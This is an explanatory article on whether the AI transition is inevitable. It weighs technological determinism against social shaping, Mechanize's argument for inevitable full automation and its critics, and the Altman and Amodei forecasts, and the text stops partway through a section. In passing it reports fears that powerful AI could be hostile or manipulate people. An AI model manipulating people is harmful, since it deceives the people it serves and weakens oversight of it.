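# Is the future of AI already decided? How the public and experts describe the AI transition, and what people can still change

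## What it means to call a technology inevitable

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from a tool with limited uses to a system that can do most human intellectual work. The term also covers the social changes that follow. As of December 2026, AI agents, which are programs that work through long tasks with little supervision, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and more than a billion people use it. Developers still have only imperfect methods to make their models behave as intended and to detect when they don't.

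People often describe the AI transition as fixed in advance, about to transform everything, overrated, beyond anyone's influence, or still open to choice. Some of these views appear in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, a news report published in the Los Angeles Times in October 2026. It covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, pictured self-driving trucks running day and night along the interstate and feared for his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. "It's going to evolve." Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, objected to the argument that Americans must build AI because China is building it, and wanted the government to regulate. Kelly Opp, of Albuquerque, compared AI to a ball that "progresses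 fast on its own" once it is rolling, and said the speed did not really bother her.

Theusch and Opp both describe AI as something that moves by itself, and they disagree only about whether that is a problem. Stewart rejects that description and says people are making decisions about AI, and making them badly. None of these disagreements is about what AI can do.

### Narratives and the names people give them

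A narrative, or frame, is a way of describing events that selects some facts, causes and actors and leaves out others. Every description of a large change has to do this, but it can leave out something important. In a passage that The New Atlantis reprinted, the historian Leo Marx criticized the stock claim that the cotton-picking machine transformed the farm economy of the American South and set off the migration of Black farm workers to northern cities. Marx thought that making a machine the subject of the sentence diverts attention from the economic and political relations between people that caused the upheaval. People bought the machines and sent the workers away. "It's going to evolve" has the same grammar. It omits the freight companies that would buy driverless trucks and the officials who would license them, and naming them shows where someone could decide otherwise.

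Many of the terms for these narratives come from people who reject them. Critics call a promise about a technology hype when they think it goes beyond the evidence and helps to attract money, talent or attention, while the executive who made the promise would call it a forecast. Dismissal is the judgement that AI's abilities or importance are greatly exaggerated, and people who hold it tend to call themselves sceptics. Resignation means disliking where AI is going while believing that one cannot affect it. Judging by a few quoted sentences, Theusch seems to fit that definition, though he would probably call himself realistic. Opp does not fit it, because she does not much dislike what she sees coming.

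Someone who uses one of these words has therefore already judged the view. The same is true of "technological determinism", which scholars mostly use to dismiss a claim they think too simple. But the term also names a serious body of argument, and anyone who calls AI inevitable is drawing on some part of it.

### Hard and soft determinism

Technological determinism is the family of views that technology develops by its own logic, that it drives social change, or both. In their *Introductory essay* to a collection on the social shaping of technology, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) accept much of the second claim, since technologies do change how people live together. They reject the claim that technology changes independently of society, and they think this belief is harmful because it leads people to ask how to adapt to new technology instead of how to shape it.

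In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner carefully defended both halves. He began with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner thought technologies arrive in a fixed order, and he pointed to three signs. Different inventors often reach the same invention at about the same time. Technology advances in small steps, so nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to draw power from the atom in 1700. Scientists can often say in general terms what will be possible decades ahead.

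He attributed these signs to two constraints. People must understand a technology before they can build it, and they also need the industry to make its parts. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but it was a toy. A useful one needs large, accurately bored iron cylinders. Making those requires a metalworking industry, which depends on specialised firms and capital that takes generations to accumulate. James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had great difficulty fitting the piston to the cylinder.

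Heilbroner offered all this as plausible, not as proof, and the evidence from simultaneous invention is weaker than it looks. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had already used it in 1922, when they asked whether the steamboat was not inevitable, given the boat and the steam engine. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that inventions which seem identical often differ in important ways. One of Heilbroner's own footnotes quotes a count of 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. Heilbroner reasonably took such clusters as a sign that inventions do not come at random, but they also suggest that when flight came within reach, a good deal about how people would fly was still undecided.

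Heilbroner argued that each kind of production requires a particular workforce and chain of command. The steam-powered factory needed operatives who came to one site and kept strict hours, and managers to supervise them. He was more cautious about technology's effects beyond the workplace. The Soviet Union called itself socialist, although its technical base resembled that of old-fashioned capitalism. Engineers credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, yet Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters. Heilbroner therefore settled for what the philosopher William James had called "soft determinism". He wrote that the computer would surely bring technicians and bureaucrats, but that it might bring either capitalists or commissars.

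The terms hard and soft determinism remained in use. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith and Marx, 1994) reprinted Heilbroner's essay as one of thirteen on the subject. According to Conley's course notes, *Technological Determinism*, the book's introduction defines hard determinism as the idea that the power to bring about change lies in the technology itself, and soft determinism as the idea that technology is one influence within a social, economic, political and cultural setting.

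The hard version fits the historical record poorly. A famous example is the claim that the stirrup created feudalism by letting riders fight at full charge without falling off. On this account, armoured cavalry was expensive, so society reorganised around landed warriors who could pay for it. MacKenzie and Wajcman point out that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England. Among the Franks, the change also depended on other conditions, including a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth. The soft version is consistent with such cases but predicts much less. The political scientist Bruce Bimber goes further and would drop the word "determinism" from the debate, according to a review of *Does Technology Drive History?* on the blog The Frailest Thing. He reserves the word for law-like links between technologies and social outcomes, and he finds such laws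 implausible.

Heilbroner gave a historical explanation for why determinism keeps coming back, even though its strong form is easy to refute. In his account, new machines keep appearing and spreading in economies that pursue maximum output or minimum cost, and technology feels like an outside force partly because the institutions that might guide it are still rudimentary. Competition adds to the impression. A firm that stands still may fail, so each firm feels forced to adopt new technology by the combined effect of what all the others do. Heilbroner expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

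### The social construction of technology

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984) argued against the idea that technology follows a fixed path. They borrowed a rule from the sociology of science, which holds that scholars should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. The belief in X-rays needs the same kind of explanation as the belief in N-rays, which do not exist. Under this rule, historians of technology can't say that a design won because it was the best, because people were still disputing what counted as best.

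Their main example is the bicycle. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) retells how, in the late nineteenth century, sports cyclists, tourists, women and elderly men brought different problems to bicycle makers, who responded with different machines. People at the time could not tell which designs would last. Young men of means liked the penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel, because it was fast and rather frightening, while other riders wanted a bicycle they were less likely to fall off.

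The air-filled tyre shows how such disputes end. UMSL's course notes *The Social Construction* record that Dunlop thought it the best cure for vibration, but few people liked the look of it and sports cyclists did not care about vibration. Then riders with air tyres began to win races. The tyre had made bicycles faster, which was not the problem Dunlop had set out to solve. After 1898, cyclists took it for granted that a bicycle had a diamond frame and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker call this "closure", when the groups that matter regard the problem as solved and the rival designs fade away.

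Air tyres were faster than solid rubber ones however people interpreted them, but the choice of speed as the test was social. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, raised a more damaging objection. He argued that studies of this kind explain where a design came from but neglect its effects on people, and that they follow the groups that had a say but overlook those that had none. The historian G. Pascal Zachary, in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), quotes a later essay in which Winner called the constructionists' concepts "distinctly impotent" for matters still undecided. Zachary thinks little has changed in the 25 years since. Scholars favour social shaping, while nearly everyone else who speaks about AI treats it as something that arrives from outside society.

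### Technological momentum

Thomas Hughes, the historian who retold the bicycle case, thought that determinists and constructionists were describing different stages in the life of a technology. According to The Frailest Thing's review, he held that social construction best explains how young systems behave, and determinism best explains mature ones. As a system matures, it gains what Hughes called technological momentum, which comes from the organisations and people that have committed themselves to it and would lose if it changed. Fandom's reading notes on *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts* quote Hughes as insisting that such systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum". The difference matters in practice because people can still redirect a system that has momentum, though with difficulty.

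The car is the familiar example. American cities that grew up before it remain partly walkable, while those that grew up after it were built on the assumption that every adult drives, so their residents can hardly choose not to. MacKenzie and Wajcman take a less familiar example from Hughes, a family of chemical processes that combine substances with hydrogen at high pressure. The German firm I. G. Farben and its predecessors used these processes to make ammonia, then wood alcohol, and then gasoline from coal. Although each step seems to follow naturally from the one before, the third depended on German governments, which wanted fuel that a wartime blockade could not cut off. The American firm Du Pont, which had no such customer, took only the first two steps.

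The weakness of the idea is that people living through a system's growth have no agreed way to tell whether they are early or late in the process, even though historians can look back and see when the system became hard to change.

### Four claims in one word

An inevitability claim is a statement that some AI development will happen no matter what people choose. "AI is inevitable" can mean at least four such claims, and different evidence would count against each.

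| What is supposed to be inevitable | The claim for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Someone will build AI that can do most intellectual work | People could build it and lastingly refrain |
| Timing | It will come by a certain year, whatever governments do | A law, an agreement or a change of incentives moves the date |
| Form | It will consist of a few very large systems in private hands | Other designs, owners or uses prevail |
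| Consequences | It will leave most office workers without jobs | Countries with the same AI fare differently |

Even when a technology seems sure to arrive, the form it takes can vary widely, as electricity shows. Early in the twentieth century both Chicago and London had electric power, and it is hard to imagine either city doing without it for long. Hughes compares their systems. Chicago had one consolidated system, which a few large power stations supplied at low cost. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations, 49 types of supply system and ten different frequencies. A Londoner might use one kind of electricity to toast bread in the morning, another to light the office and a third to read by at home in the evening. Londoners paid more for power than people in comparable American and German cities, and used less of it.

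Hughes blames a series of Acts of Parliament from 1882 onwards, not British engineering, for keeping the power systems small. The stations were small but well designed, and some of their equipment came from the United States and Germany. But the British valued their parishes, vestries and counties, and the law limited the size of power systems because a local authority could not regulate or take over one that crossed its boundary. Someone who predicted in 1882 that London would have electric power would have been right, but would have been wrong for a long time if they had concluded that it would therefore be cheap and plentiful, as in Chicago.

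A determinist can answer that London was merely late, and that every large city was heading for a unified supply sooner or later. That may be true, but the timing was still open, and Londoners paid the higher prices in the meantime. The case also gives critics of determinism reason for caution, because by most measures politics left London with a worse electricity supply. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) concludes from Hughes's longer history that electrification was contingent and path-dependent, meaning that early choices narrowed the later ones.

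A technology's timing can also shift without anyone intending it. Heilbroner notes that the system of interchangeable parts appeared in France and then in England, but failed in both because it lacked government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government backed it and labour was expensive. In 1965 Soviet reformers tied managers' rewards more closely to profit, hoping to speed up innovation. MacKenzie and Wajcman explain that innovation slowed instead, because planners still set the prices and old products that had become cheap to make were the most profitable.

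Shaping a technology means deliberately changing whether, when or in what form it develops, or who benefits from it. A delay counts even if the technology eventually arrives. Shaping AI may therefore be possible even if no government can keep it from arriving, but people often confuse shaping a technology with stopping it for good and conclude that nothing can be done. A truck driver in Minnesota may well face driverless trucks, but legislators can still affect what year the trucks may start running without a person in the cab, which roads they may use and how the savings are divided.

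The distinction also helps explain speakers who seem to contradict themselves. Zachary describes Senator Bernie Sanders as a determinist because Sanders presented AI in a 2025 video lecture as a force acting on society from outside. In the same lecture, Sanders called for a 32-hour work week without loss of pay and for higher taxes on the wealthy, so that ordinary people would share in the gains. These positions are consistent if Sanders takes the arrival of AI as given but thinks its consequences can be decided politically.

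The four claims are separate but not fully independent. If a technology arrives early, people have less time to influence its form, and its form limits its consequences. Electricity may also be too optimistic a comparison, because it never did the work of the engineers and legislators who decided how to use it. A technology that could take over their work might leave people with fewer chances to correct a bad choice than Londoners had.

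## The view that AI's course is already fixed

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job in the economy, have argued more openly than almost anyone that the AI transition is settled in advance. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) start with their own company's choice between building AI agents that take over whole jobs and building tools that help people do their jobs. They call this a false choice. Someone is bound to build agents that replace workers, they argue, because these will be so much more useful than tools, so a company can only hasten the change or wait for others to begin it.

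They base this on a claim about technology in general. They write that humanity is less like a ship's captain than like a stream running down into a valley. In their view, banning some technologies and promoting others can only delay the stream. Whatever anyone chooses now, they expect people to end up with "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and to reach them by much the same route. They go well beyond Heilbroner, who left open whether the computer would lead to a society run by capitalists or by communist officials.

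### From the telephone to full automation

Barnett and colleagues begin by noting that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or light a street with electricity before learning to generate it. They call these dependencies the tech tree, a term used in strategy games, and argue that people discover the tree rather than design it.

As evidence, they point to inventors who reached the same result at the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by passing an electric current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite, a process smelters still use. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray brought telephone designs to the US patent office, which logged Bell's filing fifth that day and Gray's thirty-ninth.

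Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples had irrigated and terraced fields, street grids around central plazas, money, a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a society's problems often have only one efficient solution. Their only AI example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like it first became available around 2020.

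People have restricted nuclear power and so far refrained from human cloning, so both look like exceptions. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power had good substitutes and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else can match. AI, in their view, offers such an advantage because a machine can in principle do any task. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They therefore expect firms that replace workers to beat firms that assist them. The essay welcomes this outcome and ends with a job advertisement for software engineers.

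In *Technocalvinism*, the most detailed reply, Drago points out that the claim has become narrower. It began as a claim that technologies in general appear soon after they become possible, and ended as a claim about the few that give their users a decisive advantage. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but the example of Hall and Héroult does little to support it. It depends on showing why societies cannot refuse such a technology.

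### Competition between societies

Parallel invention explains why an idea keeps turning up, but not why a society that dislikes an invention would have to adopt it. Barnett and colleagues address this in one sentence, saying that any nation without AI will quickly fall far behind. Scholars of technological determinism describe a fuller version of this argument, which they call military–economic adaptationism.

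Suppose many societies live side by side, and each decides which technologies to use. When a technology makes one society richer or stronger in war, its neighbours can adopt it too, or refuse and risk losing trade, territory or independence. Eventually, most of the surviving societies use the technology, including some that never wanted it. People had a choice at every step, but an observer who knew only which technologies gave an advantage could have predicted the result.

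The argument also helps explain how determinists and constructionists can both be right while finding such different things in the same history. Hughes had reconciled the two views by the age of a technological system, whereas this argument reconciles them by the scale of the history being studied. A historian who follows London's power companies for twenty years will keep seeing the influence of parishes and Acts of Parliament, while one who compares continents over several centuries will mostly notice that people adopted electricity nearly everywhere.

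The pressure is strong only when there are rivals, the technology really helps them, they have not agreed to leave it alone, and the advantage comes before those who refuse it have found another way to get by. *Water Above the Ocean*, a partly sympathetic reply to Mechanize that accepts the label "technodeterminist", uses the image of the stream to point out that a good deal of the world's water is not in the sea. Some is in mountain lakes, and some has been ice for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish still exist, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult. A determinist might fairly reply that the Amish live in a country whose army uses every technology they decline. Communities within a state can sometimes refuse a technology even when competition with other states makes it hard for the state itself to do so.

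The larger difficulty for AI is that selection among societies can take centuries, while the people now deciding about AI are thinking in years. Competition between companies works faster, since a firm can fail within a year or two, but governments can change the laws that companies operate under. The mechanism gives a good reason to expect that most countries will end up using a technology as useful as AI, but a much weaker reason to think they must all do so at full speed.

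### How replaceable inventors are

The classic evidence on parallel invention comes from *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922), which listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. For example, at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently (Kelly, 2010). Kelly, a writer on technology, goes further, arguing that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. Ogburn and Thomas were more careful in one respect. They thought an invention was inevitable once its preconditions were in place but could not be known in advance, whereas Barnett and colleagues are making a prediction.

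A list of this kind proves that parallel discovery happens, but it can't show how often, because nobody compiled a matching list of ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of protein structures, where a central database records nearly all completed work, found that separate teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9% of cases. About 0.02% of US patent applications are involved in formal disputes over who invented something first.

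Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. Let *p* be the chance that somebody else publishes the idea in a given year. The chance that nobody does so in twenty years is (1 − *p*)²⁰, assuming that *p* stays the same from year to year, which it may not. This chance is about 67% if *p* is 2% and 54% if *p* is 3%, so most such ideas would still be missing after two decades. If *p* is 10%, it falls to 12%. Clancy suspects that a *p* of 10% is nearer the truth for ideas that people can see will be important, because more people are looking for them. Clancy concludes that the broad shape of human knowledge is robust to the loss of individual discoverers, but its details are not.

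Major inventions do seem more likely than ordinary papers to have had other people working on the same idea. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) took about 190 inventions dated 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for other people who had described, attempted or built the same thing. He found some parallel effort for 105 of them, and for 72 at least two inventors had succeeded or come close. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries. Many of the classifications depended on judgement. Thomas Hancock, for example, vulcanised rubber in parallel with Charles Goodyear but seems to have started by taking apart a sample of Goodyear's product. Potter was also unsure whether Gray's work on the telephone was a serious attempt or only a description, although Barnett and colleagues present it as their most striking case.

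Potter found no parallel effort for the other 85 major inventions. Some may have depended on one person. For others, rivals probably stopped working, or never started, once the invention became known.

Larger datasets have problems too. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) groups 12,564 influential papers by the earlier work each one displaced, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. A few earlier works were displaced by far more papers than a model of independent chance events would predict. The paper concludes that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without being independent. For example, the paper credits the double helix both to Watson and Crick and to Franklin and Gosling, although Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray evidence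 before they published.

The closest thing to an experiment is a period when politics cut scientists off from one another. Clancy describes how the First World War slowed the exchange of journals between the two sides, after which the subjects of their papers drifted apart year by year. The Cold War had a similar effect on mathematics. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on it. Yet the overall quality of American mathematics does not seem to have changed much once the two sides were back in contact, which fits Clancy's picture of a robust trunk with branches that vary.

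None of this evidence bears directly on whether a society can decline a technology. Hall and Héroult could draw on the same published chemistry and hope to sell the same metal. Their case shows that neither man was necessary, but not what would have happened if nobody had wanted cheap aluminium or if governments had forbidden the work. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote in their support, wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" on the condition that knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Funders and governments strongly influence which problems investigators work on. Li and colleagues also accept that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when breakthroughs happen.

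### The Aztecs and the wheel

A comparison between isolated civilisations avoids this difficulty, because the Aztecs and the Spanish did not share journals or markets. Drago tests this comparison with the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues include among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not build wheeled vehicles, even though the Maya paved raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long.

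Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago is unconvinced, since people can push a wheelbarrow, and the Inca had llamas but loaded goods onto the llamas' backs. Carts may still not have been worth building in that terrain with those animals, in which case people responded sensibly to their incentives, as a determinist would expect. But someone who knew only that a society had wheels and good roads would have wrongly predicted carts. Determinism is not much use for forecasting if it can explain a technology's absence as easily as its presence.

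Barnett and colleagues also leave out what happened after 1519. Within about two years, Cortés and his many local allies had taken the Aztec capital, helped by smallpox and by steel, horses and guns that the Aztecs did not have. The two societies may have been on similar paths, but the Spanish were further along, and for the Aztecs that difference was decisive. The conquest is good evidence that societies with weaker technology can lose to stronger ones. It is also a reason not to assume that "roughly the same technologies" means roughly the same fate, since so much depended on who had them first.

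Drago's most serious charge is that nothing could count against the theory, because its defenders can say that any technology a society leaves unused didn't offer a decisive advantage, and that any ban is merely a delay. This is partly unfair, because Barnett and colleagues name two conditions that one can check beforehand. The technology must have no good substitute, and it must offer a large advantage soon. If a technology met both conditions and capable societies still left it alone for a long time, that would be evidence against the theory. But they never say how long. They consider a generation without human cloning too short to tell us much, and by that standard governments could hold back full automation for thirty years without proving them wrong, by which time most people now working would have retired.

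### Rare decisions and better coordination

A theory about broad trends can also miss moments when much depends on one person. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. The satellites had in fact malfunctioned. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. In the usual account, the officers on board considered firing it and Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree.

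Neither man affected whether nuclear weapons would exist, so their stories are not evidence against the claim about a technology's arrival. They are evidence against the idea that its consequences follow from the technology itself. The essay also assumes that nobody will make a decision bad enough to stop later technologies from being developed, yet a nuclear war in 1962 or 1983 would have destroyed much of the industry and science on which later inventions depended. Nobody knows how close either incident came to war, and Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning. Such cases show that individuals can matter enormously, but give little indication of how often they do.

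Another reason for doubt is that humanity may be getting better at acting together. Barnett and colleagues take several of their examples of failed control from times when governments struggled to coordinate, such as the sixteenth-century monarchs who tried to license the printing press, or early nineteenth-century Britain, which tried to stop its industrial machinery from leaving the country. Governments can now negotiate with and monitor one another in ways that those rulers could not, and AI itself might help them forecast dangers and reach agreements. If so, these past failures may be a bad guide to what better coordinated societies can do. This is speculative, however, and coordination would have to improve before the most powerful systems arrive, while AI is advancing quickly.

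### What the evidence reaches

The case for inevitability is strongest on whether AI that can do most intellectual work will arrive at all. This is the kind of goal for which Clancy expects plenty of backup inventors, because many people can see its importance in advance and well-funded teams in several countries are pursuing it. If one company withdrew, others would very probably get there as long as they kept trying. Evidence about whether inventors are replaceable can't settle whether they might all agree to stop.

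Barnett and colleagues grant that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and they urge readers to speed it up, which would make no sense if the date were fixed. The two-year gap before GPT-4 does fit a wider pattern of shorter waits since 1900. In an essay excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Potter asked the AI model Claude to estimate when each of 166 major inventions first became possible. Thirty had been plausible for more than a century before anyone made them, but 29 of those date from before 1900. Of the inventions made since then, Claude judged that three-quarters had been straightforward for ten years or less. Potter treats these figures as an AI's best guess. The list also includes only things that people eventually invented, so it leaves out the longest waits.

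A short wait between affordable chips and a finished model means that someone was ready to spend the money by 2020, not that the date was beyond anyone's control. Drago argues that people had brought this about through decisions that the pursuit of profit did not require. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return. Drago believes that such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can verify that number, but the choices very likely affected the date.

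The claim that technologies arrive in the same form and the same order has less support. In Progress Forum's *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy expects that a different history would have changed the timing, sequence and details of technologies but still led to similar broad types. One reason is that human inventors can survey the possibilities far better than evolution can, and so may find the same few useful designs by many routes. On that view, people may well build agents that can replace workers in any history, but how many companies control them, whom they answer to and which protections come first remain open. Drago would add that tools for assisting workers could stay competitive if enough talented people chose to build them. The cleaning-robot example is about labour costs and doesn't address who owns the robots.

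The essay offers almost no evidence about the consequences of full automation, and its critics on this point include determinists. *Water Above the Ocean* argues that how a society produces things does much to determine its character. Growing rice requires shared irrigation, for instance, while wheat suits family farms. By the same reasoning, a government that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to treat them well, as often happens in countries that depend on oil revenue. Anyone who expects incentives to bring about full automation should also consider what those incentives will lead to afterwards.

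The same reply compares how British colonies became independent. The author thinks the empire was bound to end because Britain was too small to keep paying for it. The American colonies broke away quickly, Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, and when India became independent, millions of people were displaced and hundreds of thousands died. Telling an Indian family in 1946 that independence was inevitable would have been true but of little use to them, because they needed to know how it would happen.

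### Whether inevitability would excuse anyone

Drago's title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved and who will be damned. "Technocalvinism" is his word for the belief that technology's path is preordained, so nobody is to blame for helping it along. Barnett and colleagues say that full automation will be good, not that they are blameless. But because they present only two choices, hastening the change or watching others do it, readers can easily conclude that joining in does no harm.

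Drago also asks why anyone would need to recruit for something inevitable. Marx held that the workers' revolution was a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and Calvin preached to people whose fate he thought God had already decided. Recruiting does not prove that Mechanize is inconsistent, because a company can believe that full automation is coming in any case and still want it sooner, or want to be the one that profits.

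But Mechanize cannot use that defence against critics and also tell recruits that their work will make a difference. Suppose another firm would do the same work on the same day if Mechanize closed. Then Mechanize's engineers change nothing, and they have no reason to join for the sake of progress. If they do make automation arrive sooner, they are responsible for everything that happens because it came early, just as a doctor who hastens a death is responsible for it even though every patient eventually dies.

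Speeding up automation may still be right. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts that delay has victims, including children that new medicines would have saved and people that self-driving cars would have kept from dying in crashes. But it insists that those who speed up automation should not pose as "innocent agents of gravity", because a faster transition leaves society less time to prepare and so increases every risk that comes with it. Barnett and colleagues mention benefits, including longer lives, material abundance and perhaps an end to chronic pain, but say little in their essay about the downsides.

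Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett, of Mechanize, put the chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Low wages need not mean poverty, and Mechanize has argued that taxes and welfare programmes would spread the new wealth widely. But governments would have to set up those programmes on a new scale and maintain them when most voters could no longer put pressure on them by striking. A company that brings full automation forward leaves governments less time to prepare.

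## The view that AI will soon transform everything

The founders of Mechanize argue that nobody can stop full automation. The heads of the largest AI companies more often promise that very powerful AI will come soon and leave nearly everyone better off. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued this in essays on their personal websites, and both say when they expect such AI to arrive.

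Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) that AI would keep improving as companies made it larger and that "massive prosperity" would follow. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024) reported that he thought it possible that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human, would exist in "a few thousand days". Two to three thousand days from September 2024 falls between early 2030 and late 2032.

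By June 2025 Altman was more confident. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "The takeoff has started." He based this on feedback loops. Researchers use AI to speed up AI research, which produces better AI, and income from AI pays for more data centres. Eventually robots might run the mines and factories that produce more robots, and the cost of intelligence would fall towards the cost of electricity. Altman still expected people in the 2030s to love their families and swim in lakes.

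Amodei gave the most detailed version of this view in his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defined "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. Most of the essay is about the five to ten years after such a system exists.

Amodei asks how much extra intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a brilliant biologist must still wait for cells to grow. But he thinks a shortage of talent is the main limit on biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, and many could have come sooner.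 Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. If AI made such discoveries ten times as frequent, 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. The argument is plausible, but some laboratories may succeed repeatedly because their first success brought them money and equipment. In that case, more intelligence would help less than he expects.

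| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: AI that finds novel insights | 2026, "likely" | AI has proved famous open conjectures |
| Altman: robots that do tasks in the real world | 2027, "may" | Not yet due |
| Altman: superintelligence | About 2030 to 2032, "possible" | Not yet due |
| Amodei: powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | Partly met, for example in mathematics |
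| Amodei: 50 to 100 years of biology | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Too early to judge |

Outside science, Amodei is less sure. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year, which he thinks would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of $2,000, income per person would reach about $12,400 after ten years, close to China's level, but only about $5,000 after five. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace.

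### The same premise as a warning

In January 2026 Amodei published a sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, about what could go wrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he wrote it to jar people and start a public debate. Amodei kept his definition of powerful AI and asked readers to imagine themselves as a national security adviser. In this scenario, 50 million people appear somewhere in the world around 2027, all more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to work far faster than anyone else. The adviser would have to ask whether they were hostile, whether terrorists or a dictator might use them, and whether they would put everyone else out of work simply by competing peacefully.

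Amodei calls this period "both turbulent and inevitable", but he also calls the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling. He treats the arrival of powerful AI as settled, but not its consequences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who did much to start the field of AI safety, is far more pessimistic. He and others once hoped to find ways to align powerful AI with human interests, but came to fear that it would manipulate people instead.

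In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, the political scientist Farrell (2025) traces the hopes and the fears about AI to the same small community. Its members took from the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge the idea that an AI smarter than people would keep improving itself until human life changed beyond recognition. Farrell argues that both the hopes and the fears help AI companies, which can claim to be building a better future and preventing a worse one. He doesn't accuse most of these people of hypocrisy, and he accepts that the early breakthroughs might not have happened without such visions.

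However, an idea's origin does not show whether it is true. Farrell also doubted that current methods would lead to self-improving AI soon. Seven months later, Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI. This made Farrell's doubt harder to defend, although people still directed the work.

### AI's arrival told as natural history

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, published in February 2026, Emilio Barkett of Columbia University closely analyzed *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, which examines how a writer's wording and omissions relate to the writer's position. The "imaginary" of the title is a shared public vision of a desirable future that technology is supposed to bring about. Barkett wanted to know why the heads of two rival companies, who differ in temperament and attitude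 to risk, describe that future so similarly.

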